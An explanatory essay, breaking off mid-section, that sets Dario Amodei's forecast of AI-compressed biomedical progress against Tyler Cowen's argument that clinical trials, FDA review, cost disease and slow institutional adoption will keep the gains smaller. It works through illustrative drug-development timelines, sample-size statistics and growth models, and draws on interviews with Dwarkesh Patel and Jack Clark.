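# Tyler Cowen's doubts about Dario Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

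## Amodei's forecast of October 2024

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecast a "compressed 21st century", in which sufficiently capable AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and has worked in biology and neuroscience. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, replied that people, institutions and law would make progress slower than Amodei expects. Much of their disagreement concerns drug testing.

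### From the laboratory to the patient

Researchers first look in the laboratory for a compound that acts on a disease, and test it on cells and animals. Before starting clinical trials, the tests in people, a developer in the United States must send the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also decides whether a drug may be sold there. The FDA has 30 days to let the trials start or put them on hold. Trials usually run in three phases, each larger than the last. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, part of its public guide to drug development.

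| Phase | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather early evidence on benefit and more on safety | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and catch rarer side effects | About 25 to 30% |

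At these rates, about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach Phase 3, and six or seven get through it. The company then sends the FDA all its data. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. Human testing and review together therefore take from a little over two years to more than seven, not counting any gaps between stages.

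For decades the FDA generally wanted two convincing studies, the second to check that the first result wasn't due to chance. According to the Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026), the agency's leaders made one study the default in February 2026, although roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already needed only one.

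A trial's length also depends on what it measures. Its endpoint is the outcome that researchers compare between groups, such as survival. If that outcome would take too long to observe, they may use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that they expect to predict it. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes the accelerated approval pathway, which since 1992 has let companies win approval based on surrogate endpoints and run a confirmatory trial afterwards.

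### What the forecast claims

The forecast's 5 to 10 years begin only when what Amodei calls powerful AI exists, and the essay leaves aside when that will be. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but also saw ways it could take much longer. Slow medical progress in the years after 2024 would therefore not by itself be evidence against the forecast. On what he called an aggressive timeline for AI, the results would be in place 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

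Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can independently complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

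The essay lists what a compressed century might contain:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- cuts of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and prevention or cure of most genetic disease
- cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

Amodei says he used no rigorous method to draw up the physical-health items and expects to get details wrong. He concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it, because nobody would have lived long enough to show it.

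The essay treats spreading wealth as a separate problem from inventing treatments, and Amodei writes that he is less confident in AI's ability to raise growth and reduce inequality than in its ability to invent. He calls growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default. Even if AI raises economic growth only modestly, his biomedical forecast could still be correct.

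### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei places his forecast between two positions he rejects. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. The second is that data or social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. To find a point in between, he borrows from economics the idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of something when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes asking how much more gets done when there is more intelligence, and what other shortages limit the gain.

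Amodei names five limits on what greater intelligence could achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at a fixed pace and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before. The second is a possible lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them, and cleverer physicists would face the same shortage. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even much more intelligence would improve predictions only slightly. The fourth limit is human constraints, including the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The fifth is physical laws, which cannot be broken.

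The other limits may loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments might develop a way to get the same knowledge from cells in a dish. It might also help improve the trial system, or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials. In Amodei's view, intelligence runs into bottlenecks at first and gradually finds ways around them, and the main unknown is how fast this happens. By the same reasoning, he expects AI to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people imagine, because the other limits remain.

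### Why tenfold

In biology, the first limits are the speed of experiments, the quality of data and the complexity of living things. Many biologists therefore conclude that AI will do little more than help analyse results. Amodei answers that they have the wrong kind of system in mind. He describes a virtual biologist that invents new ways of measuring, chooses experiments and directs people or robots to run them, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

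Amodei bases his estimate of the speed-up on the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year has driven more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques with many uses, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. At ten a year, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 discoveries, which would take 50 to 100 years at the old rate.

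Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent is the scarce input. A small number of people make these discoveries, and often the same people make more than one, which looks more like skill than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often cheap or afterthoughts, so money alone does not explain them. The forecast's arithmetic depends above all on his belief that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so millions of AI copies could pursue them in parallel.

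Amodei argues from examples, and he marks his numbers as guesses with words like "perhaps" and "arguably". The CRISPR example shows that a usable idea can go unused for decades. It is harder to tell from the successes how many equally promising ideas researchers tried and found useless, which matters if AI is going to produce ideas by the thousand. The step from discoveries to medicine as a whole also depends on his claim that everything else mostly follows from them. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and speed up tenfold while the other half keeps its old pace, progress as a whole is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. That only just reaches the bottom of his range, and five years would fall well short of it.

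Amodei is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. The two views are compatible because parallel work increases the number of projects without shortening any of them. If a line of research needs five rounds of animal experiments and each round takes six months, a million AI scientists can run many such lines at once, but the first result still takes two and a half years. Choosing better experiments may reduce the number of rounds, but Amodei thinks some will always be necessary because nobody can work out everything by logic alone.

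### The essay's answer on clinical trials

Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle to the progress Amodei forecasts. He agrees that they involve needless bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their slowness to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, and it takes a very large study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance.

A rule of thumb from statistics shows how strong this effect is. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave it for trials that compare the average result in two groups:

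n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary anyway. The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect where none exists, which requires the observed difference to be about 2 standard errors from zero. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which adds another 0.84 standard errors. The true difference, d, must therefore equal 2.84 standard errors. The standard error of a difference between two groups is √(2s²/n), so solving for n gives 2 × 2.84² × s²/d², or about 16s²/d².

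The standardized effect is d divided by s, and the rule becomes 16 divided by its square. Norman, Monteiro and Salama (2012), in *Sample size calculations*, give the results for effects conventionally called small, medium and large: 400 patients per group at 0.2, 64 at 0.5 and 25 at 0.8. Testing a drug with four times the effect therefore takes a sixteenth of the patients. They also worked through a trial of whether home monitoring lowers blood pressure. With the largest effects in an existing review of such trials, an average drop of 6.9 mm Hg, a new trial would need 75 people per group, compared with 4,624 for the smallest, a drop of 1 mm Hg.

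So the statistics support Amodei on the size of trials, at least where the outcome is a measurement like blood pressure. When the outcome is an event, such as a heart attack, the number of patients needed also depends on how common the event is. By Norman and colleagues' figures, a drug that cuts a risk by a quarter needs about 1,025 patients per group if 20% of untreated patients have the event, and about 12,550 if only 2% do. Trials must also be large enough to detect side effects, and 25 patients are too few to reveal one that affects one person in a thousand. The formula also doesn't account for time. A better drug for a slow disease needs fewer patients, but researchers may still have to wait years for the endpoint unless they have a reliable surrogate.

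Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months and arguably should have been approved in about two. Roll Call's *FDA authorizes first COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) counts 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the FDA's decision on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Homeland Security Digital Library's *First COVID-19 Vaccine Approved* says the average vaccine takes about 10.7 years. The FDA's decision was an emergency use authorization, which an agency official said was "not an FDA approval" in a statement carried by BioPharma Dive.

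The vaccine's effect was very large. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper from German and Austrian allergy societies, reports 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 among those on placebo, an efficacy of 95%. The combined second and third phase began in July 2020, and the FDA acted on it in December. Yet the trial had a planned enrolment of 44,000, and fewer than 1% of the placebo group had fallen ill by the time of that count. The trial is good evidence that a strong treatment can get through trials and review quickly in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for other diseases, because trials for a fast-spreading infection can reach their endpoint within weeks, while few trials for chronic illnesses can.

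Based on this case, Amodei assumes that a drug takes about one year from start to finish. He argues that trials can fit within 5 to 10 years if many drugs are tested at once and each line of treatment needs only "a few tries". Three attempts in a row would take three years. He adds that better animal and cell models, or simulations, might predict human results well enough to make some of those attempts unnecessary. He thinks this is most needed for drugs against ageing, where the natural endpoint is decades away. He hopes that reliable biological markers of ageing will let researchers see results sooner.

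### Whether people will use the cures

Amodei thinks biomedicine has an advantage over technologies like nuclear power because medicines, though cumbersome to develop, generally do go into use once they exist. But later in the essay he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits will reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort. He also worries about people who refuse the new treatments, as some refuse vaccines, though he expects most of them to change their minds when the choice is an individual one. In a footnote, he adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

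Amodei also names Cowen in his sixth footnote, on the second of the two positions he rejects: that data and social factors limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little. He acknowledges that the position might look like a straw man, but writes that "careful thinkers" such as Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern. He does not consider it crazy, but he does not think either man fully holds it.

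## Why Cowen expects slower progress

Cowen replied directly to Amodei in an October 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. In two sentences of his own, he says that he agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because he considers people's flaws and the limits set by today's institutions and laws "more binding than Dario does". The rest of the post is a link to the essay and a passage copied from it on marginal returns to intelligence, which gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots.

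Economists call a constraint binding when loosening it would raise output. Amodei had named human constraints as one of his five limits, so Cowen's disagreement in his reply is only about how strong they are. He gave no number or date there and did not mention drugs, trials or the FDA. He gave his reasons elsewhere, mostly while answering the different question of whether AI will make the whole economy grow explosively.

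Cowen has explained at length twice why he expects slower progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference 2024 and published the conversation on 9 January 2025 as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans* (2025). Patel began by asking why AI would not bring economic growth of 20% a year or more. On 3 February, Cowen (2025) made much of the same case in writing in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He uses medicine as an example in both.

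### Drugs and the system that approves them

Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years would now come in 10, but would still have to go through "our system of clinical trials and regulation" at the end. He thought the difference would be immense over time but would not feel revolutionary for a long while. He was using round figures to explain why growth would rise only modestly. If every such delay were literally halved, a century of progress would take 50 years, whereas Amodei expects it to take 5 to 10.

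In the February post, Cowen supposes that AI produces good drug ideas ten times as fast. He writes that until the FDA "gets its act together", the rate of drug approval will be the constraint rather than the rate of discovery. This implies that reform could loosen the constraint. He adds that many obstacles are not regulatory, such as slow adopters, employees who hate AI, and energy shortages.

To illustrate the argument with invented but plausible numbers, suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover, 6 to test in people and 1 to review.

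| Illustrative case | Discovery (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, trials and review in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Tenfold faster drug discovery would make the whole process only 1.6 times as fast, and instant discovery would save only another six months. Getting close to Amodei's assumption of about one year per drug would require shorter trials.

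The result depends heavily on how long trials and review take. Seven years is near the top of the range that the FDA's figures imply. If they took about two years, the bottom of that range, the total would fall from 7 years to 2.5, nearly three times as fast. The economist Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says in *Report estimates FDA reform could unlock trillions in economic value* (2026) that getting through the FDA takes about a decade, most of it spent on trials of effectiveness. Philipson was speaking for a free-market group that wants shorter reviews. If trials and review took ten years, the total would fall from 15 years to 10.5.

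If the process takes 7.5 years, no drug that AI discovers could reach patients within the first five years of powerful AI, and only those that researchers began work on in the first two and a half years would arrive within ten. Amodei also allows for "a few tries" at each line of treatment. If each try had to go through the whole process after the previous one finished, three tries would take 22.5 years.

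### Delay per drug and drugs per year

The table follows a single drug, but Cowen's remark about ten times more ideas concerns the number of drugs approved each year, which can rise even if no drug arrives sooner. Six-year trials can overlap, so a thousand of them could in principle finish in the same year. After the initial wait, new treatments would arrive much more often than they do now, but only if the capacity for trials and review grew along with the number of ideas.

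That capacity includes patients willing to enrol, hospitals with staff to treat and monitor them, money, and FDA reviewers and inspectors. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the example of recruiting 1,000 patients across 10 sites, which takes time however good the drug is.

Suppose hospitals can start trials of 100 new drugs a year. At the FDA's success rates, six or seven of them will get through Phase 3. If AI raises the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000, hospitals can still test only 100, so six or seven still succeed. But if AI also improves the choice of candidates enough to double the share that succeed, the number of new drugs would double without more trial sites. Cowen's argument is therefore strongest if AI supplies more candidates of the same quality, and weaker if it can predict which ones will work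 in people.

Recent history fits Cowen's argument but doesn't prove it. *Uneven Frontiers*, a page from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Either a shortage of trial capacity or a decline in the quality of the candidates would explain this. To fit 50 to 100 years of approvals at the current rate into 5 to 10 years, the FDA would have to approve about 500 drugs a year.

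### Cost disease

Most of Cowen's other arguments are about GDP. One is based on cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians' pay must keep up with pay in industries where output per worker has risen, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive, and sectors where productivity grows slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy.

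Cowen told Patel that government, healthcare, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy, and stressed that his numbers were guesses. He expects these sectors to use AI poorly, and thinks it would take around 30 years for them to be pushed aside as a result. Cowen writes that, to convince an AI researcher of this, he would have them sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

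A calculation shows why the gains shrink. Suppose half of all work is in a fast sector and half in a slow one, and people want the products of both in fixed proportions. If productivity doubles in the fast sector, the economy needs only three quarters of the old labour to produce the same goods, so output can rise by a third. The slow sector then employs two thirds of all workers. A second doubling in the fast sector adds only 20%, and no number of further doublings can raise total output above twice its original level.

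Cost disease could slow GDP growth without stopping anyone from inventing a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but it matters more once a treatment reaches the clinic. Healthcare is one of Cowen's slow sectors, so hospitals may be slow to use what AI offers. Trials also take a lot of doctors' and nurses' time, which would become more expensive if AI raised pay elsewhere.

### Weak links and the value of intelligence

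The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, published in 1993, is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product succeeds only if every task goes well, so the tasks' chances of success multiply. If nine tasks each go right 99% of the time and the tenth only 50%, the product succeeds 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine good tasks raises that to just 50%, while bringing the weak one up to 99% raises it to 90%.

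Cowen expects that humans will soon be the weakest performers wherever they work with AI, and that much of the extra intelligence of better models will be wasted there. He makes an exception for specialized calculations that a machine can do without human collaborators. Predicting a protein's shape comes close to that exception. But clinical trials need patients to enrol and take the treatment, doctors to record what happens, and officials to judge the results, so in medicine the O-ring argument is mainly another argument about trials.

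Cowen also doubts that intelligence is as scarce or as valuable as Amodei believes. He told Patel that IQ has surprisingly little effect on wages, and that very successful people combine high ability in eight or nine areas with a lot of determination. He also said that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

The wage evidence has little bearing on scientific discovery, because most jobs do not involve any and a scientist who invents a widely useful technique usually captures only a small part of its value. The clean water example is more persuasive, but it is about delivering something people already know how to make. It is therefore more relevant to whether cures will reach the poorest countries, a question on which Amodei is himself less confident, than to whether researchers will find them.

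### How fast new technologies spread

Scholars of diffusion, the spread of new technologies into everyday use, have generally found it slower than even well-informed observers expected. Cowen writes that electricity arguably took up to forty years, though he thinks AI will spread faster. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives a similar account of past technologies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He explains that factories built around steam power had to reorganize production, and some had to move, before they could benefit from small electric motors placed throughout the building.

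Cowen told Patel that he trusts AI experts on what the models will be able to do, and trusts people who study diffusion on how quickly society will adopt them. When asked for specific bottlenecks, he pointed to the audience and said "Humans." He expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes the world, including from people who see its benefits but had prepared their children for a different life. He declined to predict the outcome.

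A new pill needs much less reorganization than an electric motor did, because doctors can prescribe it through an existing system. The history of electricity is a better guide to how soon drug companies, hospitals and the FDA will change their work to take advantage of AI.

The February post also notes that US growth has stayed very close to 2% a year through enormous technological change, and that market prices did not suggest that traders expected a rapid transformation. Both points concern only the economy, so neither is evidence against the compressed 21st century.

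### The bottleneck argument as a formula

Charles Jones has turned the idea of weak links into a formal model. In its simplest version, an economy has some tasks that are easy to automate and others that are hard. If AI makes the output of the easy tasks unlimited, total output grows by this factor:

new output / old output = 1 / (1 − s)

Here, s is the easy tasks' share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If easy tasks made up half of the economy, making them unlimited and free would double output.

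This version assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half. The elasticity measures how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another, and a value below 1 means it does so poorly. For other values below 1, the right-hand side is raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a much smaller gain from Jones' essay, in which replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result when the elasticity is 0.2. So even when everyone agrees on how much AI can automate, the size of the gain depends on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

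The formula also fits the drug example, because the stages of development happen one after another and their times add up. Discovery takes 5 of the 12 years, so s is 5/12, and instant discovery would make the process about 1.7 times (12/7) as fast.

Jones and Tonetti, a Stanford colleague, then simulated future growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They describe the March 2026 numbers as preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last of the weak links.

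These models support the logic of Cowen's argument, but he did not derive his forecast from them. He told Patel that an earlier Jones model relied too much on one factor, population, and he wrote in the February post that standard growth models will not give reliable answers about AI. After finishing the essay, Jones went on leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Amodei's company, Anthropic, on 30 June 2026.

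Benjamin Jones, another economist, applies similar reasoning to research itself, which is closer to Amodei's subject. His paper *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) opens with the same passage from Amodei that Cowen quoted, and calculates the marginal return to intelligence. In his model, the short-run return equals the share of the research budget spent on machines, including AI. If that share is 30%, making the machines 1% better speeds up progress by about 0.3%. The return falls as the machines improve at the tasks they already do, and rises as they take over more kinds of task. By this reasoning, an AI that could replace animal or human tests would do more for medicine than one that was only better at designing molecules.

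### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year, which the February post calls "very much a guess". The difference is hard to notice over one year, but an economy that grows at 2.5% instead of 2% has about 5% more output after ten years and 22% more after 40 (1.025⁴⁰ is 2.69 and 1.02⁴⁰ is 2.21). Cowen gave the same estimate in January 2026 and said a full point was possible, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026).

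This is optimistic compared with official forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

Cowen's guess about economic growth can't be converted into a forecast for medicine. GDP includes healthcare spending but not the value of the extra years people live, and a cheap cure for an expensive disease could even reduce that spending. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's health gains might matter more to human well-being than its effect on growth.

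### Optimism about biomedicine

Cowen says in the February post that none of his views on the speed of progress rest on doubts about the models. He was also hopeful about medicine well before Amodei's essay. In *The Biomedical Revolution Needs a Few Economists*, Cowen (2023) called the period a golden age for biomedicine, citing mRNA vaccines, progress against malaria and dengue, and new obesity drugs.

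In July 2025 Cowen repeated the general argument to the Economist, and Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* reproduces his remarks. He said that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back. His examples were energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and slow institutions. He was again talking about the economy and did not mention clinical trials.

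Cowen had applied the argument to medicine a few months earlier in *Tyler Cowen*, a spring 2025 interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol. He said that biology and medicine were "on the verge of a true golden age", although much of the field had looked stuck ten years before. He had since become far more optimistic about computational biology, partly because many talented young people had applied to his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, to work in biomedicine. But he said that if AI turned out to be great at discovering drugs, clinical trials and the FDA would each become "a bigger bottleneck", and rapid improvement in only one area would not be enough.

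Some of the slow institutions Cowen described affect research before trials begin. He told Topol that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of US medical research, had become far too conservative and took too long to award grants. He contrasted it with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California that can decide on a purchase in less than a day. Arc's speed shows that institutions can avoid some of the delays Cowen worries about, but it helps with laboratory research rather than trials.

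## Replies to Cowen in 2025

Most people who replied to Cowen in 2025 disputed his view of economic growth, because he had talked about it most. Other writers discussed Amodei's medical forecast or the FDA without replying to Cowen, but some of their arguments are relevant to his doubts. Patel's challenges came first, in the interview published that January.

### More workers in every sector

Cost disease depends on scarce labour, because hospitals and concert halls have to match the wages that more productive industries pay. Patel pointed out that AI could end that scarcity by giving every barbershop and restaurant, not just Google, a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease was only one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful, the other four limit output more and each further unit of intelligence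 adds less.

Patel's objection works against the string-quartet version of the argument, at least for jobs that AI can do alone. It doesn't refute Cowen's general version, but we learn little from that version until someone names the other inputs and shows how scarce they are. In drug trials, those inputs include patients and time. AI workers could search medical records for eligible patients, fill in forms and analyse results, but they couldn't shorten a two-year follow-up period.

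Patel also suggested that diligent AIs would get drugs through the FDA by writing "the best report the FDA has ever seen". Cowen agreed that the AIs would be smart and conscientious but said that trials and regulation would remain. The FDA's timetable supports his point, since even instant review would save less than a year per drug. Better paperwork might save more time by closing the gaps between phases or preventing rejections, but it would not shorten the years patients spend taking the drug during trials.

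### A billion extra minds

Patel thought it odd to expect large gains from reforming institutions such as the National Institutes of Health, but hardly any from billions of extra minds. Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that the extra minds would run into regulation and a shortage of energy. He welcomed signs of a nuclear power revival but said it could take ten years or more, and would then supply only a "smidgen" of what Patel's vision required.

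The two expectations are compatible. In the 12-year drug example, halving the seven years of trials and review would cut the total to 8.5 years, making the process 1.4 times as fast. If AI had already cut discovery from five years to six months, the same reform would cut the total from 7.5 years to 4, making the process 1.9 times as fast. So reform is worth more when intelligence is plentiful. But this gives governments a stronger reason to reform, which Cowen left out of his answer.

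Patel then brought up Charles Jones, who had told the same conference that population was the main input to his growth model. Patel said that putting ten times as many people into the model makes growth explode. Cowen rejected the model and doubted that even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. He said the quality of the best people and institutions was what mattered, and gave the example of Renaissance Florence, which had only about 60,000 people. Patel asked whether a world of 100 million people could have today's economy. Cowen said no, because a shrinking population can destroy an economy even though a growing one doesn't bring proportional gains.

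Florence is a single, exceptional example, and Cowen had used better evidence before. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he observed that the development of Korea, China and India had given the world economy many more potential researchers, yet average US growth was higher in the 1960s than in recent years. This shows that more talent does not guarantee faster growth, but nobody knows how fast the United States would have grown without the added talent. If discoveries become harder to make over time, the world may need more researchers just to keep growth steady.

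Jones also supports Patel's case less than one would expect from his model. As Cowen noted in the interview, Jones himself was not predicting very rapid growth.

### China's 10% growth

Patel cited China as a historical example, since it grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping came to power. At that rate an economy becomes 17 times as large in 30 years. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 per person and was still a middle-income country, perhaps a little ahead of Mexico. He added that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5% a year.

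The low starting point matters because a poor country can copy richer ones. China could build power stations and factories to designs that other countries had spent decades improving, whereas the richest economies have to invent what they build next. But the example shows that officials, workers and builders in an enormous country can keep up with very fast change for a generation. People's resistance to change therefore doesn't hold every economy to growth of around 2%. If AI did the inventing, rich countries would be more like China in the 1980s, with a stock of unused designs, and Cowen did not address that possibility.

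The comparison is less helpful for medicine. A country that adopts an existing drug can rely on trials that researchers elsewhere have already run, but a drug that AI has just designed has no trial record.

### Whether intelligence runs out of things to do

In economics, the "lump of labour" fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Critics of the interview accused Cowen of a similar "lump of intelligence" fallacy. They said he treats the demand for intelligence as fixed, when people would keep finding more uses for it.

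Cowen makes the milder claim that extra intelligence adds less and less, not that it adds nothing. In the February post, he declines to treat AI as simply more labour, more capital or higher productivity. He compares it to Star Trek technology that has fallen into the backyard, which people must learn to combine with everything else they do. In a 2026 interview on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop*, he predicted that AI would produce more biological ideas than people would know what to do with, and that millions of people would find work running experiments to test them. He would not expect that if he thought the amount of useful work was fixed.

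Diminishing returns can still allow a large effect. If output rises with the square root of intelligence, a hundred times as much intelligence gives ten times the output, even though each addition helps less than the last. If output rises with the tenth root, the same increase gives only 1.6 times the output. Cowen has offered reasons to expect a result closer to the second case, but he hasn't offered a measurement that rules out the first.

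### Whether half a point assumes weak AI

The same critics argued that Cowen's growth figure makes sense only if AI stops improving not far above its level at the time. But Cowen does not assume this. He has said that none of his views rest on pessimism about the models, and he told Patel he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts on hard economics questions within three years.

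His estimate has also barely changed as the models have improved. In August 2023 he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth, and in the *Strange Loop* interview he still put it at half a point. He cited the late 1990s as support, when ordinary software and better inventory management raised productivity growth by about that much. He agreed that AI was far better than 1990s software, but said that its quality "is not the bottleneck". His position is consistent, but it means that better models alone can never count as evidence against it. He said he would raise the estimate if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI.

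The criticism is stronger if it concerns how much AI will do without people. The podcast's host, Joel Hellermark, suggested that Cowen was assuming a human bottleneck in every field, and Cowen agreed. Hellermark gave the example of call centres, where AI agents might soon do the whole job. Cowen expected call centres to be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy, most of which would still involve people for another 20 or 30 years. Without general-purpose humanoid robots, he said, people would still have to do physical work. They would also have to persuade others, deal with politics and accept legal liability.

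Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes operating robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He and Cowen may therefore agree about how intelligent the systems will be but differ on how much they can do in a laboratory or a hospital. Cowen told Hellermark that biology would see the largest gains after software, and that over roughly 40 years "we'll basically cure everything that kills people". This forecast concerns medicine rather than growth, and its period is four to eight times as long as Amodei's. But its goal is more ambitious than most of Amodei's list, so they probably disagree less than the difference in years implies.

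### Jack Clark on growth and government

On 28 March 2025, Cowen interviewed Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Cowen asked how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years, taking 2.2% as the current average. Clark's pessimistic case was 3% and his optimistic case about 5%, so he did not argue for explosive growth. His low figure is close to the 2.7% that Cowen's extra half a percentage point would give, and Cowen gave 5% as his own upper bound.

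Clark's reasons were similar to Cowen's. He expected the part of the economy that AI speeds up most to be small at first, and large sectors such as healthcare to adopt AI slowly. He also expected trouble whenever AI had to deal with the physical world. Self-driving cars had looked very promising, but then took a long, difficult effort to spread. He had just read a paper on training robot hands in which the best success rate was 60%, and said he would not buy a robot butler that held his baby that reliably. He said he would be proved wrong if AI could build and automate factories at a surprisingly fast compounding rate.

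Cowen predicted that powerful AI would affect some parts of the US government last, since they sometimes still run software from the 1960s. Clark thought government might move slightly faster than Cowen expected, because AI matters to national security, politicians want growth and voters want more change than they are getting. He expected more resistance from some very large, established companies. Cowen then asked how a department could replace half its staff with AI, and whether it would first have to hire more people. Clark said it would work only if the AI was powerful enough to help plan the change, and even then political will might be lacking. He also saw a high chance of a political movement to protect existing jobs by law.

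This is a weak reply to Cowen's doubts about medicine. Clark himself said AI would probably face its strongest legal obstacles in healthcare, because of rules on personal data that have been hard to update. When his child bumps their head, he asks Claude for reassurance while calling the advice nurse, but he cannot give Claude's assessment to his health provider. A person there has to decide whether to prescribe anything.

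Cowen's doubts about lifespan concerned biology. Clark said he would not be surprised if his child lived to between 130 and 150. Cowen thought doctors might keep a body alive to 130, but he still estimated 100 for most people because he considered the brain very hard to repair without losing the person. Faster trials would not remove that limit. Clark replied that AI might help researchers find experiments and treatments that have so far been too complicated for them.

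### Whether regulators will adapt

Cowen's point about drug approval would be weaker if the FDA changed. *AI and the FDA*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution in September 2025, discusses what might make it change. The post is probably by the economist Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on the blog. It begins with a forecast by the policy writer Dean Ball that AI will soon produce so many new drugs that the FDA's backlog reaches a record. Ball expects that a prominent start-up will threaten to move somewhere friendlier, such as the United Arab Emirates, and that regulators will eventually clear the backlog in a way that many people consider reckless.

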